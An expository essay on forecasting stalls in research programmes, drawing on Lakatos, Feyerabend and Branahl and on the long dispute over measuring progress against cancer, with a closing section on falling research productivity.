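# Forecasting stalls and plateaus in research programmes

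## What a research stall is and why it is hard to call early

A research stall is a long period in which a field makes little or no progress on some stated measure although people keep working in it. On a graph of that measure, the stall appears as a plateau. Funding agencies, companies, governments and graduate students choosing thesis topics would all like to know about a stall before it happens. Stalls are hard to call early because fields also slow down temporarily and then recover with their ideas intact, and during the slow period the two can look identical. The practical question is whether anything visible at the time distinguishes them.

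A research programme is a line of work whose members keep certain shared core ideas while revising the rest. A temporary slowdown is a fall in the programme's rate of progress that ends without any change in those core ideas. A conceptual bottleneck is an obstacle that more money, people or time will not remove without a new idea or method. An external constraint is an obstacle outside the ideas themselves, such as missing money, instruments or data.

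A research stall is a lack of progress in knowledge or in performance on a task, whatever happens to the budget. A funder can cut money from a field that is still producing results, or keep funding one whose main measure has not moved in decades. The "AI winters", periods of sharply reduced funding and interest in artificial intelligence, may or may not coincide with stalls in the research, and in fusion energy the usual dispute is over whether money or ideas ran short. Funding cuts and stalls can also cause each other. A laboratory without enough money stops producing results, and a field that stops producing results tends to lose its funding some years later. Budgets are therefore a poor measure of progress, even though they are much easier to look up.

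### Lakatos on progressive and degenerating programmes

Much of the philosophical discussion of when a line of research has gone bad starts from Imre Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted to judge whole lines of research instead of single theories. He did so because, as he read the history, scientists hardly ever drop a theory over one failed prediction and are often right not to.

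A research programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the core alone implies nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky. To make a prediction, an astronomer has to add auxiliary hypotheses, known as the protective belt, about the planets' positions, masses and speeds. When a prediction fails, we can conclude only that something in the core or the belt is false, and the programme's members agree to look for the fault in the belt. If a planet strays from its ellipse, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another body pulling on the planet.

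The members also have a rough plan of which simplifications to remove, and in what order. Lakatos called this the positive heuristic. Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled that out, so he let the two revolve around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, turned the points into balls (the mathematics delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade), and let the balls spin, wobble and pull on one another. In Lakatos's telling, he started to look anxiously at the observations only at about this stage. A long list of unexplained observations is therefore weak evidence of trouble, since Newton's programme had an enormous list when it was at its healthiest.

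A research programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that the previous version and its rivals did not, and if such predictions come true at least now and then. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back on schedule after his death. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only absorb known facts, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's stock example was Marxism. Its early theorists expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, and when the revolution came in Russia instead, their successors explained it afterwards.

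### Why he denied "instant rationality"

Lakatos rejected the rule that researchers should leave a programme when it starts to degenerate. He thought that nothing available at the time of the decision can settle whether a programme is finished, and he called the hope of settling it then "instant rationality".

He argues in part that novelty takes time to show. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, trailed its rival for decades and seemed only to redescribe what everyone knew. Then in 1905 it explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, and overtook the rival. Scientists also tend to recognise a decisive failure only once they have a better theory. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but they treated this as another unsolved problem and counted it as a refutation only after Einstein's theory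 explained it.

Lakatos once believed that a research programme has a natural "saturation point". He withdrew this claim in a footnote, because nobody can predict a limit to people's capacity to invent new theories within a programme, or rule out that some of those theories will succeed. If he was right, studying a programme's ideas cannot show that it has no successful theories left to produce.

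Lakatos's best example is a programme that took a century to succeed. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed, anonymously, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, because he thought every atom was a compound of hydrogen atoms. Many measurements disagreed, including that of chlorine, at about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving the methods of purification, replacing many accepted techniques. Some elements still did not have whole-number weights. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, worn down by these exceptions, declared the idea to be without foundation. His colleague Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were exact but that imperfect methods might still explain the gap. James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas, using an argument that must have seemed conclusive: if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, chemists would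 be able to separate them, and they could not.

Atoms of the same element can differ in weight. Hydrogen, for example, has a heavier form, though nobody isolated it until the twentieth century. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school, above all Frederick Soddy, worked out that two kinds of atom can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. The obstacle had been the rarely stated assumption that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. More careful chemistry could not have removed it, which makes it a very clear example of a conceptual bottleneck. The solution came from a distant research programme. Soddy later compared the chemists' hard-won atomic weights to the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

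Lakatos called his account of Prout a rational reconstruction, and he admits in his notes that he tidied it (Prout himself denied that there were any anomalies, and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36). More important, Lakatos chose Prout because the programme recovered. Few people write case studies of the nineteenth-century hunches that chemists abandoned for good, and a forecaster needs to know how many of those there were.

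In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, applied the standard to a live dispute between two programmes that tried to explain differences between groups in IQ scores, one by environment and the other by heredity. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that programme moved into the lead thirteen years later, when James Flynn published evidence of very large score gains between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but a forecaster who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have been wrong.

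### Why not wait a little longer?

Lakatos's account sets no time limit for judging a programme. His friend and opponent Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that without one, standards that judge only with hindsight have no practical force, since what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. But any limit is arbitrary. If you may wait, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" The standard is therefore either empty, because nobody knows when to apply it, or, if it has a limit, open to the complaint that Lakatos himself made against philosophers who discard a theory at its first failed test.

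Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He held that a scientist may rationally take the risk of sticking with a degenerating programme, even after a rival overtakes it, provided the scientist doesn't deny its poor record. It is irrational, he wrote, "to deceive oneself about the risk". But he added that journal editors should refuse such a scientist's papers and that research foundations should refuse funding, which seems to blur his own distinction between appraisal and advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Feyerabend's dilemma as still an open problem.

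A forecaster has an easier task than Lakatos had. Giving a 70% chance that some measure will stay flat until 2035 does not imply that anyone who continues the research after 2035 is irrational. The date lets people score the forecast. Feyerabend's question is a decisive objection to a rule for deciding when a programme is over, but a much weaker objection to a probability. Lakatos's remark about risk comes close to suggesting that we use a probability.

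### Stagnant programmes and the four causes of standstill

Lakatos's two categories both assume that a programme's predictions are being tested and either come true or fail, so they fit badly where nobody can run the test. In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) therefore added a third category, the stagnant programme, for work that has so little contact with experiment that no one can yet tell whether it is going well or badly. A programme must meet all four of his criteria to count as stagnant.

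1. *Pure theorising.* Empirical results have been missing for so long that the programme's own members see the lack as a problem. Branahl gives no number of years, and thinks that each discipline has its own rough sense of how long is too long.
2. *Singularity.* No rival programme is making headway on the same questions.
3. *Benign epistemic limits.* Something outside the researchers' control blocks progress. Bad theories and faulty methods do not count, and neither does simply having finished the work.
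4. *Scientific value.* The discipline still cares enough about the questions to keep people and money on them.

The criterion about limits does most of the sorting, and from it one can separate four causes of standstill.

A research programme may stall because its work is finished. Branahl borrows the physicist Werner Heisenberg's idea of closed theories, such as Newtonian mechanics and Maxwell's electrodynamics, which people still use although their foundations hold no more surprises. Or the core ideas may be wrong, so that researchers are struggling with a problem that would disappear if they started from better ones. Or an external constraint may stop progress, as when the decisive experiment needs a machine that nobody can build or afford. In 1920 the historian J. B. Bury asked whether progress might stop because scientific instruments had reached their limit while there was still plenty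 to know. Finally, the limit may be human ability. Branahl groups this with missing instruments and admits that it is speculative, since nobody can measure what people could in principle work out.

For a forecaster the causes differ mainly in what would end the standstill:

| Cause | What more money does | What would end the standstill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work is finished | Buys refinements | Nothing; people move to other questions |
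| The core ideas are wrong | Buys more patches to the protective belt | A new core, perhaps from a rival programme |
| An external constraint binds | Helps, if money can buy what is missing | The instrument, the data or the funding arrives |
| Human ability is the limit | Probably little | A new way of thinking or a new tool, or nothing |

Conceptual bottlenecks fall in the rows for wrong core ideas and for human ability. Prout's case is harder to place than the table suggests. His core idea was roughly right, and the faulty assumption was in the protective belt, where his followers were looking. The closest fit is a limit on what chemists of that period could think of, and Branahl allows that some limits apply to an era rather than to humans in general. But he also holds that a programme with plenty of data and no theory that fits them can never be stagnant, because its members can always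 decide to adjust the theory or discard it. Prout's followers had plenty of data, but they searched for the right adjustment for about a century without finding it, and Stas wrongly decided to discard the theory.

Branahl's own example is fundamental physics. The Standard Model describes the known particles and every force between them except gravity. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found its last missing piece, the Higgs boson, in 2012. The model leaves much unexplained, including dark matter. Since the 1970s physicists have proposed well over a hundred theories of what lies beyond it, and no experiment has confirmed any of them. Present colliders reach energies of roughly 10⁴ GeV. Three of the four forces may merge at around 10¹⁵ GeV, and new particles could exist anywhere in between. The proposed Future Circular Collider, which would cost about 20 billion dollars, might reach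 10⁵ GeV in some forty years. A very generous estimate for a different technology is 10⁷ GeV. On this view, physicists could already have the right theory and be unable to check it directly for centuries.

Others blame the same plateau on the programme's core assumptions. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that her colleagues rely too much on aesthetic criteria and that some of the puzzles they work on may not be real problems. Branahl grants part of this and limits his label to the branches where unreachable energy is clearly the obstacle. If energy is the constraint, a bigger machine has some chance of ending the stall, though even the generous estimate falls eight orders of magnitude short of the merging point. If the core assumptions are wrong, the machine will mostly rule things out. Branahl suggests that funders might "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of movement before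 building, but it is hard to see where much movement would come from without new instruments, apart from indirect evidence.

### Does the label shelter failing programmes?

Members of a failing programme have a strong incentive to call it stagnant, since the word suggests sound work and bad luck. Branahl anticipates this and answers that under his criteria no programme can be both stagnant and degenerating. A programme with a wrong core fails the test of benign limits, so it is degenerating, whatever its members call it.

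That answer is only as reliable as the judgement of insiders and the funders who listen to them. On his account, whether empirical results have been missing for too long depends on the shared feeling of researchers in the field, whether a rival exists depends on majority opinion in the discipline, and value shows up in funding and the number of active researchers. The absence of rivals is especially hard to judge, because a programme that absorbs most of the posts in a field makes it harder for anyone to build an alternative. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to unite gravity with quantum physics, shows the difficulty. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) rates it degenerating by Lakatos's criterion, because it had produced no new testable predictions. But Lakatos would have researchers leave only for a progressive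 rival, and string theory had none, so the verdict has no practical consequence. The paper also notes that string theory had attracted more researchers than its competitors.

In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, the science writer John Horgan asks the funder's version of the question: when do we decide that some of the fruit is out of reach? Branahl says only that stagnant phases may be long but not endless, which leaves open Feyerabend's question of how long to wait. The category of stagnation helps describe why a programme is standing still, but it is no use as a forecast until somebody adds a date.

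### What a testable forecast has to state

Many predictions that science will stall have no date. In 1969 the biologist Gunther Stent suggested that biology might one day complete its empirical findings, and no one can ever show that he was wrong because he gave no deadline. A checkable forecast must name a measure, a threshold, and a date. For example, "Particle physics is stuck" could be restated as "No experiment will confirm a particle outside the Standard Model before the end of 2040", where the measure is the number of such particles confirmed and the threshold is one.

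In 1860 Stas had good evidence that better purification was not bringing the measured weight of chlorine closer to a whole number. If he had forecast that no chemist would get it to within a tenth of a whole number by purification by 1900, he would have been right, because every ordinary sample contains the same mixture of two kinds of chlorine atom. Instead he concluded that the idea of whole-number weights had no foundation, which was wrong. His evidence justified forecasting a stall but not rejecting the programme, and it is easy to slide from the first to the second.

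Forecasting a bottleneck is harder than forecasting a stall. By definition, extra effort won't remove a bottleneck, so the forecast also needs a condition about effort, such as spending staying level or rising. If funding ends partway through, a lack of progress is only weak evidence that the ideas are the problem.

Forecasters then look for indicators, which can be leading (changing before progress does) or lagging (changing some time after). The top energy of planned colliders is a leading indicator for particle physics, because it limits what experimenters will be able to see directly decades from now. Horgan's *Scientific American* article cites the sharply rising average age of Nobel laureates, especially in physics, as a sign that science is slowing down. Prizes often come decades after the work, so this trend is at best a lagging indicator.

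A hit is a forecast of a stall that then happens as predicted. A false alarm is a forecast of a stall that doesn't happen, or that ends soon after the forecast. A miss is a stall that nobody forecast. Lead time is the time between the warning and the stall. Earlier warnings give more lead time but produce more false alarms. A forecaster who waits until the plateau is obvious will rarely be wrong, but the warning will no longer be useful.

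### How much one signal is worth

When a problem is rare, even a fairly good signal of it is usually a false alarm. Suppose that 10% of slowdowns are conceptual bottlenecks, and that a signal appears in 60% of bottlenecks and 20% of other slowdowns. Only 25% of the slowdowns with the signal would then be bottlenecks. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable count of the real ones.

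Take 1,000 slowdowns. Of these, 100 are bottlenecks, and the signal appears in 60 of them. The other 900 are something else, and the signal appears in 180 of those. So 240 slowdowns show the signal and 60 of them are bottlenecks, which is 25%. Written as Bayes' rule:

P(bottleneck | signal) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

The signal raises the probability of a bottleneck from 10% to 25%, and its absence lowers the probability to about 5% (40 out of 760). But a forecaster who announces a bottleneck every time the signal appears will raise three false alarms for each hit, and will still miss 40 of the 100 real cases. A 25% probability could well justify putting some money into a rival approach, but it would be a bad reason to close a laboratory.

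The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If 30% of slowdowns were bottlenecks, the same signal would raise the probability of a bottleneck to about 56%. The missing count of failed programmes therefore matters a great deal, and a few famous revivals or collapses can't supply it.

Combining signals helps if they are independent. Two independent signals, each as good as the one above, would raise the 10% to 50%. In practice, signals will often share a cause. The same disappointing results may lead insiders to complain and newcomers to go elsewhere, and then the second signal adds little to the first. A single signal that still catches 60% of bottlenecks would reach 50% by itself only if it appeared in fewer than 7% of the other slowdowns.

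## Measuring progress: the case of cancer research

Forecasting a stall requires a measure of progress, and in some fields the choice of measure determines the conclusion. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, critics and leaders of American cancer research read much the same national statistics but disagreed about whether decades of work had achieved anything.

The "war on cancer" is the popular name for the expansion of research that followed the National Cancer Act of 1971. According to The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, it would have been harder to win support for the act without promises that a cure was close. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency in charge, tended to report progress as rising survival rates. By 1986 it had also adopted a goal of halving the country's cancer death rate by 2000.

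### Bailar and Smith's five numbers

In May 1986 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an assessment by John Bailar, a Harvard biostatistician who had once run the NCI's own cancer control programme, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, examined US data for 1950 to 1982. They set several measures side by side:

| Measure | Period | Change |
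| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer deaths | 1962–1982 | 278,562 to 433,795 (up 56%) |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | 151.0 to 188.8 (up 25%) |
| Deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age | 1962–1982 | 170.2 to 185.1 (up 8.7%) |
| New cases per 100,000, adjusted for age | 1973–1981 | 368.2 to 399.4 (up 8.5%) |
| Patients alive after five years, relative to the general population | diagnosed 1973–1978 | 46.8% to 49.2% |

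Most of the rise in the number of deaths came from a larger and older population. To remove the effect of ageing, statisticians average the death rates of all age groups using fixed weights, in this case each group's share of the 1980 population. This gives the death rate the country would have had if its mix of ages had always been the same as in 1980. Bailar and Smith thought this rate, for all cancers together, was the best single measure of progress. It was rising slowly, even though survival rates were slowly improving.

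Bailar and Smith rejected the number of new cases as a measure of progress because it depends on how hard doctors look. Reported breast cancer cases jumped in 1974, when the public learned that the wives of the President and the Vice President both had the disease and many women went for screening. Deaths from breast cancer did not change correspondingly, so they concluded that the extra cases included harmless lesions that nobody would have found in another year.

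Diagnosing harmless lesions also raises the survival rate. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are alive after five years. If screening adds 20 people whose lesions would never have killed them, then 60 of 120 are alive and survival has risen from 40% to 50%, but the same 60 people have died. Earlier diagnosis has a similar effect. A patient who will die at 70 regardless of treatment counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find the tumour at 64 instead of 67. In trials of lung cancer screening, the screened group had more and earlier diagnoses and much better survival than the control group, but about the same number of deaths.

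Congress's auditors asked in GAO (1987) whether the reported gains in survival were real or "a statistical mirage". According to The Cancer Letter's *Progress Measures "Adequate," Committee Says* (1988), they found that survival had truly improved for 11 of the 12 cancers they studied, though often by less than the published figures. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, defended survival rates as a measure of progress by comparing them with deaths divided by new cases, which allows for cancer becoming more or less common. This correction is sensible when the disease really does become more common, but it helps less with diagnoses of harmless lesions, since each one both raises survival and lowers the ratio of deaths to cases.

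Even with deaths as the measure, people disagreed about which deaths to count. Some colleagues wanted to leave out lung cancer, which had risen steeply because of smoking. Without it, the 8% rise in the death rate since 1950 became a 13% fall. Bailar and Smith answered that stomach and cervical cancer should then be left out too, because their decline owed little to better treatment. Without all three, the rate was almost flat, at 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980. By picking among measures, they wrote, "one can convey any impression from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster".

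They concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer" and called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure". They made exceptions for patients under 30 and for a few rarer cancers. They wanted research to shift towards prevention and thought the goal for 2000 was unrealistic.

### The replies

The NCI's leaders objected mainly that deaths are a slow measure of progress. Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, and David Korn of Stanford pointed out in a letter to the journal that many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975 or earlier, when the extra funding had only just begun. Peter Greenwald, the NCI's head of prevention, told his advisers that 18% of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972. The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986) also quotes the cancer physician James Holland,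 who insisted that many cures already existed and said, "They just haven't come out of the computer yet."

Bailar and Smith replied that most cancer patients who die do so within two or three years of diagnosis, and that breast cancer, the main exception, caused only 9% of cancer deaths. Any large improvement in survival by 1981 should therefore have appeared in the 1983 figures, but none did. They dismissed "rosy rhetoric about research results still in the pipeline".

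The most important letter for forecasting came from two epidemiologists in Texas, Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, who compared cancer death rates in 1950 and 1980 by age group. The rate had fallen in every group under 50 and risen in every older group. It was down 31% at ages 30 to 34 and up 21% at ages 65 to 69. Bailar and Smith answered that these percentages were misleading, because the rate in the younger group had fallen only from 25.1 to 17.3 deaths per 100,000, while the rate in the older group had risen from 597.6 to 722.7, a far larger change in deaths.

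That answer is right for counting the dead but much weaker for prediction. Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who had helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, agreed in *Progress Against Cancer* (1989) that deaths from all cancers are the right thing to measure, but called the American assessment "profoundly wrong" because it lumped all ages together. A cancer at 70 may come from something the patient breathed or smoked in the 1930s, whereas a cancer at 35 can only come from more recent causes, so changes in cancer deaths appear first among the young and later among the old.

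Doll then examined death rates at ages 20 to 44 in England and Wales. Of 49 types of cancer (counting men and women separately), 28 had fallen by more than 10% since the early 1950s and 13 had risen by that much. Deaths in childhood had roughly halved, almost entirely because of treatment. He concluded that "we are clearly winning the war". He made exceptions for breast and prostate cancer, where trends under 45 may be a poor guide to trends later in life, and he looked at children separately because their cancers have different causes and respond differently to treatment. A cohort of men who smoke less will carry its lower risk into old age, but we can infer little about the cancers of 70-year-olds from a cure for childhood leukaemia.

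Later American data support Doll's forecast. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that by 2006 cancer death rates were falling in every age group, and that the fall had started earlier and was larger in percentage terms in younger groups. They attribute this partly to smoking, which peaked among men born around the 1920s and women born around the late 1930s. Doll's forecast is hard to score precisely because he gave no date or size for the decline he expected, but he was right to treat death rates among younger people as an early sign of the overall trend.

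### How long deaths take to respond

A new treatment changes the national death rate only after researchers have tested it, doctors have adopted it, and enough patients have lived who would otherwise have died. Bailar and Smith's two or three years cover only the time from diagnosis to death. Adoption was often the slow part. In 1976 the Italian oncologist Gianni Bonadonna reported that chemotherapy after surgery helped women with breast cancer, but according to Ezra Greenspan, an oncologist who wrote to the journal in 1986, doctors did not use it widely until the 1980s. The American death rate from breast cancer began to fall in 1989, thirteen years after Bonadonna's report, and part of that fall came from earlier detection. So the NCI's defenders were right about the lag, at least for breast cancer.

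Prevention takes even longer to reduce death rates. American men began quitting smoking in the 1950s and 1960s, but their lung cancer death rate did not peak until 1990. Women started and quit smoking later, and their rate did not begin to fall until 2002. *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries* estimates that the declines from those peaks had prevented about 822,000 lung cancer deaths among American men by 2017, but only about 100,000 among women.

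The lag also varies. *Will the Scottish Cancer Target for the year 2000 be met?* points out that patients who live longer with their disease also die of it later, so as treatment improves, the death rate takes longer to reflect changes in how many people are getting cancer. A forecaster who waits for the death rate to confirm a stall or a recovery may be judging research as it stood ten to thirty years earlier.

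### Portents of change

The dispute reached the Senate, which asked for an outside committee to decide how to measure progress against cancer. The committee, which included Bailar, finished its report in 1988 and published a summary as *Measurement of progress against cancer* (1990). It called deaths the ultimate measure of the disease's impact. It also recommended adding to the direct measures a second set, which tracks what the public, doctors, health services and scientists are doing now that is likely to change the number of cancer cases and deaths later. Bailar later called these measures "portents of change". Smoking is the standard example, and others are the share of women who have mammograms and the share of patients who get the best available treatment.

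Portents are what this report calls leading indicators. The committee warned that they are only as good as the evidence linking them to deaths, and that people had often failed to turn promising research into results. This warning is a useful test of the signs visible at the time.

By 1986 there was already strong reason to expect that the decline in smoking would reduce lung cancer deaths. The share of American men who smoked had dropped from 52% in 1963 to about 35% in 1983, and researchers knew roughly how much lung cancer smoking causes and how long it takes to develop. New lung cancer cases among white men had already fallen by 4% between 1982 and 1983. Bailar and Smith agreed, writing in 1987 that a drop in lung cancer deaths would "surely follow". If we read "we are losing the war" as a forecast that the cancer death rate would keep rising, it was wrong, because the rate peaked in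 1991. But Bailar and Smith had themselves identified the main reason it would fall.

The evidence for chemotherapy in early breast cancer was much stronger by 1989 than in 1986. Doll cited an overview of 28 trials in which chemotherapy cut the yearly odds of death by about 22% for women under 50, while the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen cut them by about 20% for older women. He said this boded well but was too recent to show in national statistics.

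Discoveries about the biology of cancer were the hardest to judge. Albert Braverman, a New York oncologist, objected in 1986 that Bailar and Smith had treated the new molecular genetics as one more fad. He wrote that this work had given researchers their first specific data on what is chemically wrong inside a cancer cell. He was right that it was different from earlier fads, but nobody in 1986 could have estimated how many lives it would save.

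### The second verdict, in 1997

*Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) repeated the analysis eleven years after the first paper. The cancer death rate, age-adjusted to the 1990 population, rose from 189.6 per 100,000 people in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fell to 200.9 by 1994. Although the overall rate changed little, death rates since 1970 had fallen by about a quarter among people under 55 and risen by 15 to 20% among those over 55.

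The age weights had also become disputed. The government and the American Cancer Society had recently announced a larger decline, using the populations of 1940 and 1970 as their standards. Those populations were younger, so they gave more weight to the ages at which death rates were falling. Bailar and Gornik objected that this overstated the decline. They were right if the question was how many Americans were dying of cancer in the 1990s.

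They saw little reason to change the verdict of 1986, apart from some real successes, such as those against childhood cancer and Hodgkin's disease. They also forecast that the decline would probably continue and grow, and that even if the rate rose again, falling tobacco use would bring it down within a few years.

According to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), the US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, resulting in about 4.8 million fewer deaths than if it had stayed at its peak. The number of deaths is still rising, and the society expects about 626,000 in 2026, so people who prefer that measure can still call the War on Cancer a defeat. The public was also slow to notice the falling death rate. In 2004, after the rate had been falling for thirteen years, a cancer survivor writing in Fortune (2004) asked, "Why have we made so little progress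 in the War on Cancer?"

### What caused the fall

In *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the society's researchers credit less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, without dividing the total among them. Jemal and colleagues do report how much each type of cancer contributed to the decline between 1990 and 2006. Grouping their figures for men by the most likely cause gives a rough split:

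| Cancers (men, 1990–2006) | Share of the decline | Likely main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung, larynx, mouth and throat | 41% | Less smoking |
| Prostate | 24% | Treatment and screening, in disputed proportions |
| Colon and rectum | 17% | Screening and treatment |
| Stomach | 6% | Less bacterial infection, better food storage |
| Leukaemia and lymphomas | 5% | Treatment |
| All others | 7% | Mixed |

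The prostate row is the least certain. Blood testing for prostate cancer spread during the 1990s, but one large trial found a benefit and another found none, and deaths also fell in countries that tested much less.

Smoking, by contrast, can explain little of the decline among women, because their lung cancer rate was still rising for most of this period. Breast cancer accounted for 37% of the decline and colorectal cancer for 23%, in both cases through a combination of screening and treatment.

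Reduced smoking's share of the fall in men's cancer mortality seems to have grown since. *Trends in US Adult Smoking Prevalence, 2011 to 2022* reports that male cancer mortality fell 38.2% from 1990 to 2019 and that lung cancer accounted for 47% of that fall. The 47% is only a rough estimate of smoking's part, because some of the recent fall in lung cancer deaths comes from new drugs, and smoking also causes cancers of other organs.

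Bailar was therefore largely right that prevention would do more than treatment, at least for men and until the mid-2000s. However, the successes in breast and colorectal cancer came partly from the treatment research he wanted to cut back.

### The doubt about molecular medicine

Bailar and Gornik also doubted that drugs based on molecular biology would do much better than older drugs. They accepted that the optimism might be justified, but said it sounded just like earlier claims for chemotherapy, tumour viruses and immunology.

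Some of those drugs arrived soon. In November 1997, six months after the paper, US regulators approved rituximab, an antibody that attaches to a protein on certain lymphoma cells. It combines a mouse part that binds the target with a human part that activates the immune system. Ira Pastan's laboratory at the NCI had announced work towards such antibodies in August 1988, and The Cancer Letter reported it in the same issue as the committee's findings. Trastuzumab followed for breast cancer in 1998 and imatinib for a form of leukaemia in 2001. Immunotherapy took longer. In 1996 James Allison's group showed that blocking a natural brake on immune cells could make tumours in mice disappear, and the first drug to block it in people, ipilimumab, reached the market in 2011.

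Between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021, five-year survival rose from 32% to 62% for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Among patients whose cancer had spread, it rose from 16% to 35% for melanoma and from 2% to 10% for lung cancer. The objection about harmless lesions applies much less here, because cancer that has spread is seldom harmless. Better scans can still inflate these figures by finding small metastases in patients whom doctors would once have classed as earlier-stage, but that could hardly explain a doubling on its own.

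The doubt was mistaken for several cancers, though it held up better for the national death rate, where smoking and screening still accounted for much of the change. It can't be graded firmly because it set no date. The reasoning was weaker than the conclusion. If every wave of cancer research arrives with the same excited language, that language doesn't help distinguish good waves from bad ones, and a forecaster should ignore it rather than count it against the new wave. The drugs already in human trials would have been better evidence, and by May 1997 both rituximab and trastuzumab were far along.

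### The goal for 2000

The official goal is the easiest forecast to check, because it had a specific measure, threshold and date. In 1986 Greenwald called the goals "achievable, if the country is willing to make the effort". Bailar and Smith called them unrealistic. Halving the rate in 14 years would have meant cutting it by nearly 5% every year, and it was still rising at the time.

*Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow, But NCAB Says It's Too Early* (The Cancer Letter, 1990) reported signs, a decade before the deadline, that the plan would fail. The plan depended on intermediate targets, most of which were far from being met. It aimed to cut adult smoking to 15% or less, but in 1987 31% of men and 28% of women smoked, and the rates were falling by only about one point a year. At most 19% of women in the recommended age groups had mammograms, against a target of 80%. The share of calories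 that women got from fat had not changed in over a decade, and budgets were far below what the plan required. The NCI's advisers fairly replied that data ending in 1987 were too old to judge a plan from the mid-1980s. Korn, by then chairman of the NCI's advisory board, admitted that the goals had been "a bit speculative".

Even complete success in reducing smoking could not have halved the cancer death rate by 2000, since most of the benefit would have come later. In 2006, six years after the deadline, the rate was 21% below its peak for men and 12% below its peak for women. By 2023 it had still not halved.

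The government has since set the same goal again. The Cancer Moonshot programme aims to cut cancer mortality by 50% by 2047, according to *The Impact of Implementing Indicators of Quality of Oncological Care*. The rate has fallen by about 1.3% a year on average since 1991, but halving it in the 25 years from 2022 would require a fall of about 2.7% a year.

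## Output per unit of research effort

The cancer death rate partly reflects what a country gets from medical research, but not how much research it took. Economists who study growth therefore divide progress by research effort and call the result research productivity. It has been falling in almost every field they have examined, often for several decades. A long fall appears while progress is still steady, but it is an unreliable early warning of a stall because a field can keep advancing for a very long time as its research productivity falls. In drug discovery, where the fall was very steep, people noticed the trend decades before they could explain it well.

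### Growth divided by effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use an equation that many models of economic growth share:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in some measure of output. For a single technology, the measure might be the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn. For the whole economy, the measure is total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

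The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the going wage for scientists. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000 (all adjusted for inflation). It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of the money goes on equipment, the industry employs only 500 scientists in each year, but its equipment budget has quadrupled. The equipment available to each scientist can therefore grow a lot while the effective number of researchers stays constant.

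Economists calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers, so an error in either figure affects the estimate.

### The fall since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the US economy had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or about 5% a year, which halves it every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from a 23-fold rise in the effective number of researchers, while growth in total factor productivity dropped by a bit less than half.

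The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for half a century, but by the end this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Crop yields kept growing only because agricultural research expanded substantially. For disease, the output was years of life saved, and the effort was the number of clinical trials or scientific articles. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per cancer trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one.

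### When effort stops growing

Suppose that 1,000 effective researchers in a field produce growth of 2% a year. If their productivity halves every 13 years, the field will need 2,000 of them after 13 years to keep growing at 2%, and 4,000 after 26 years. If it still has only 1,000, growth will fall to 1% and then to 0.5%. Falling research productivity therefore slows growth if the number of researchers levels off, but not if it keeps doubling every 13 years, so a forecaster has to estimate how long funders will keep paying for the doublings.

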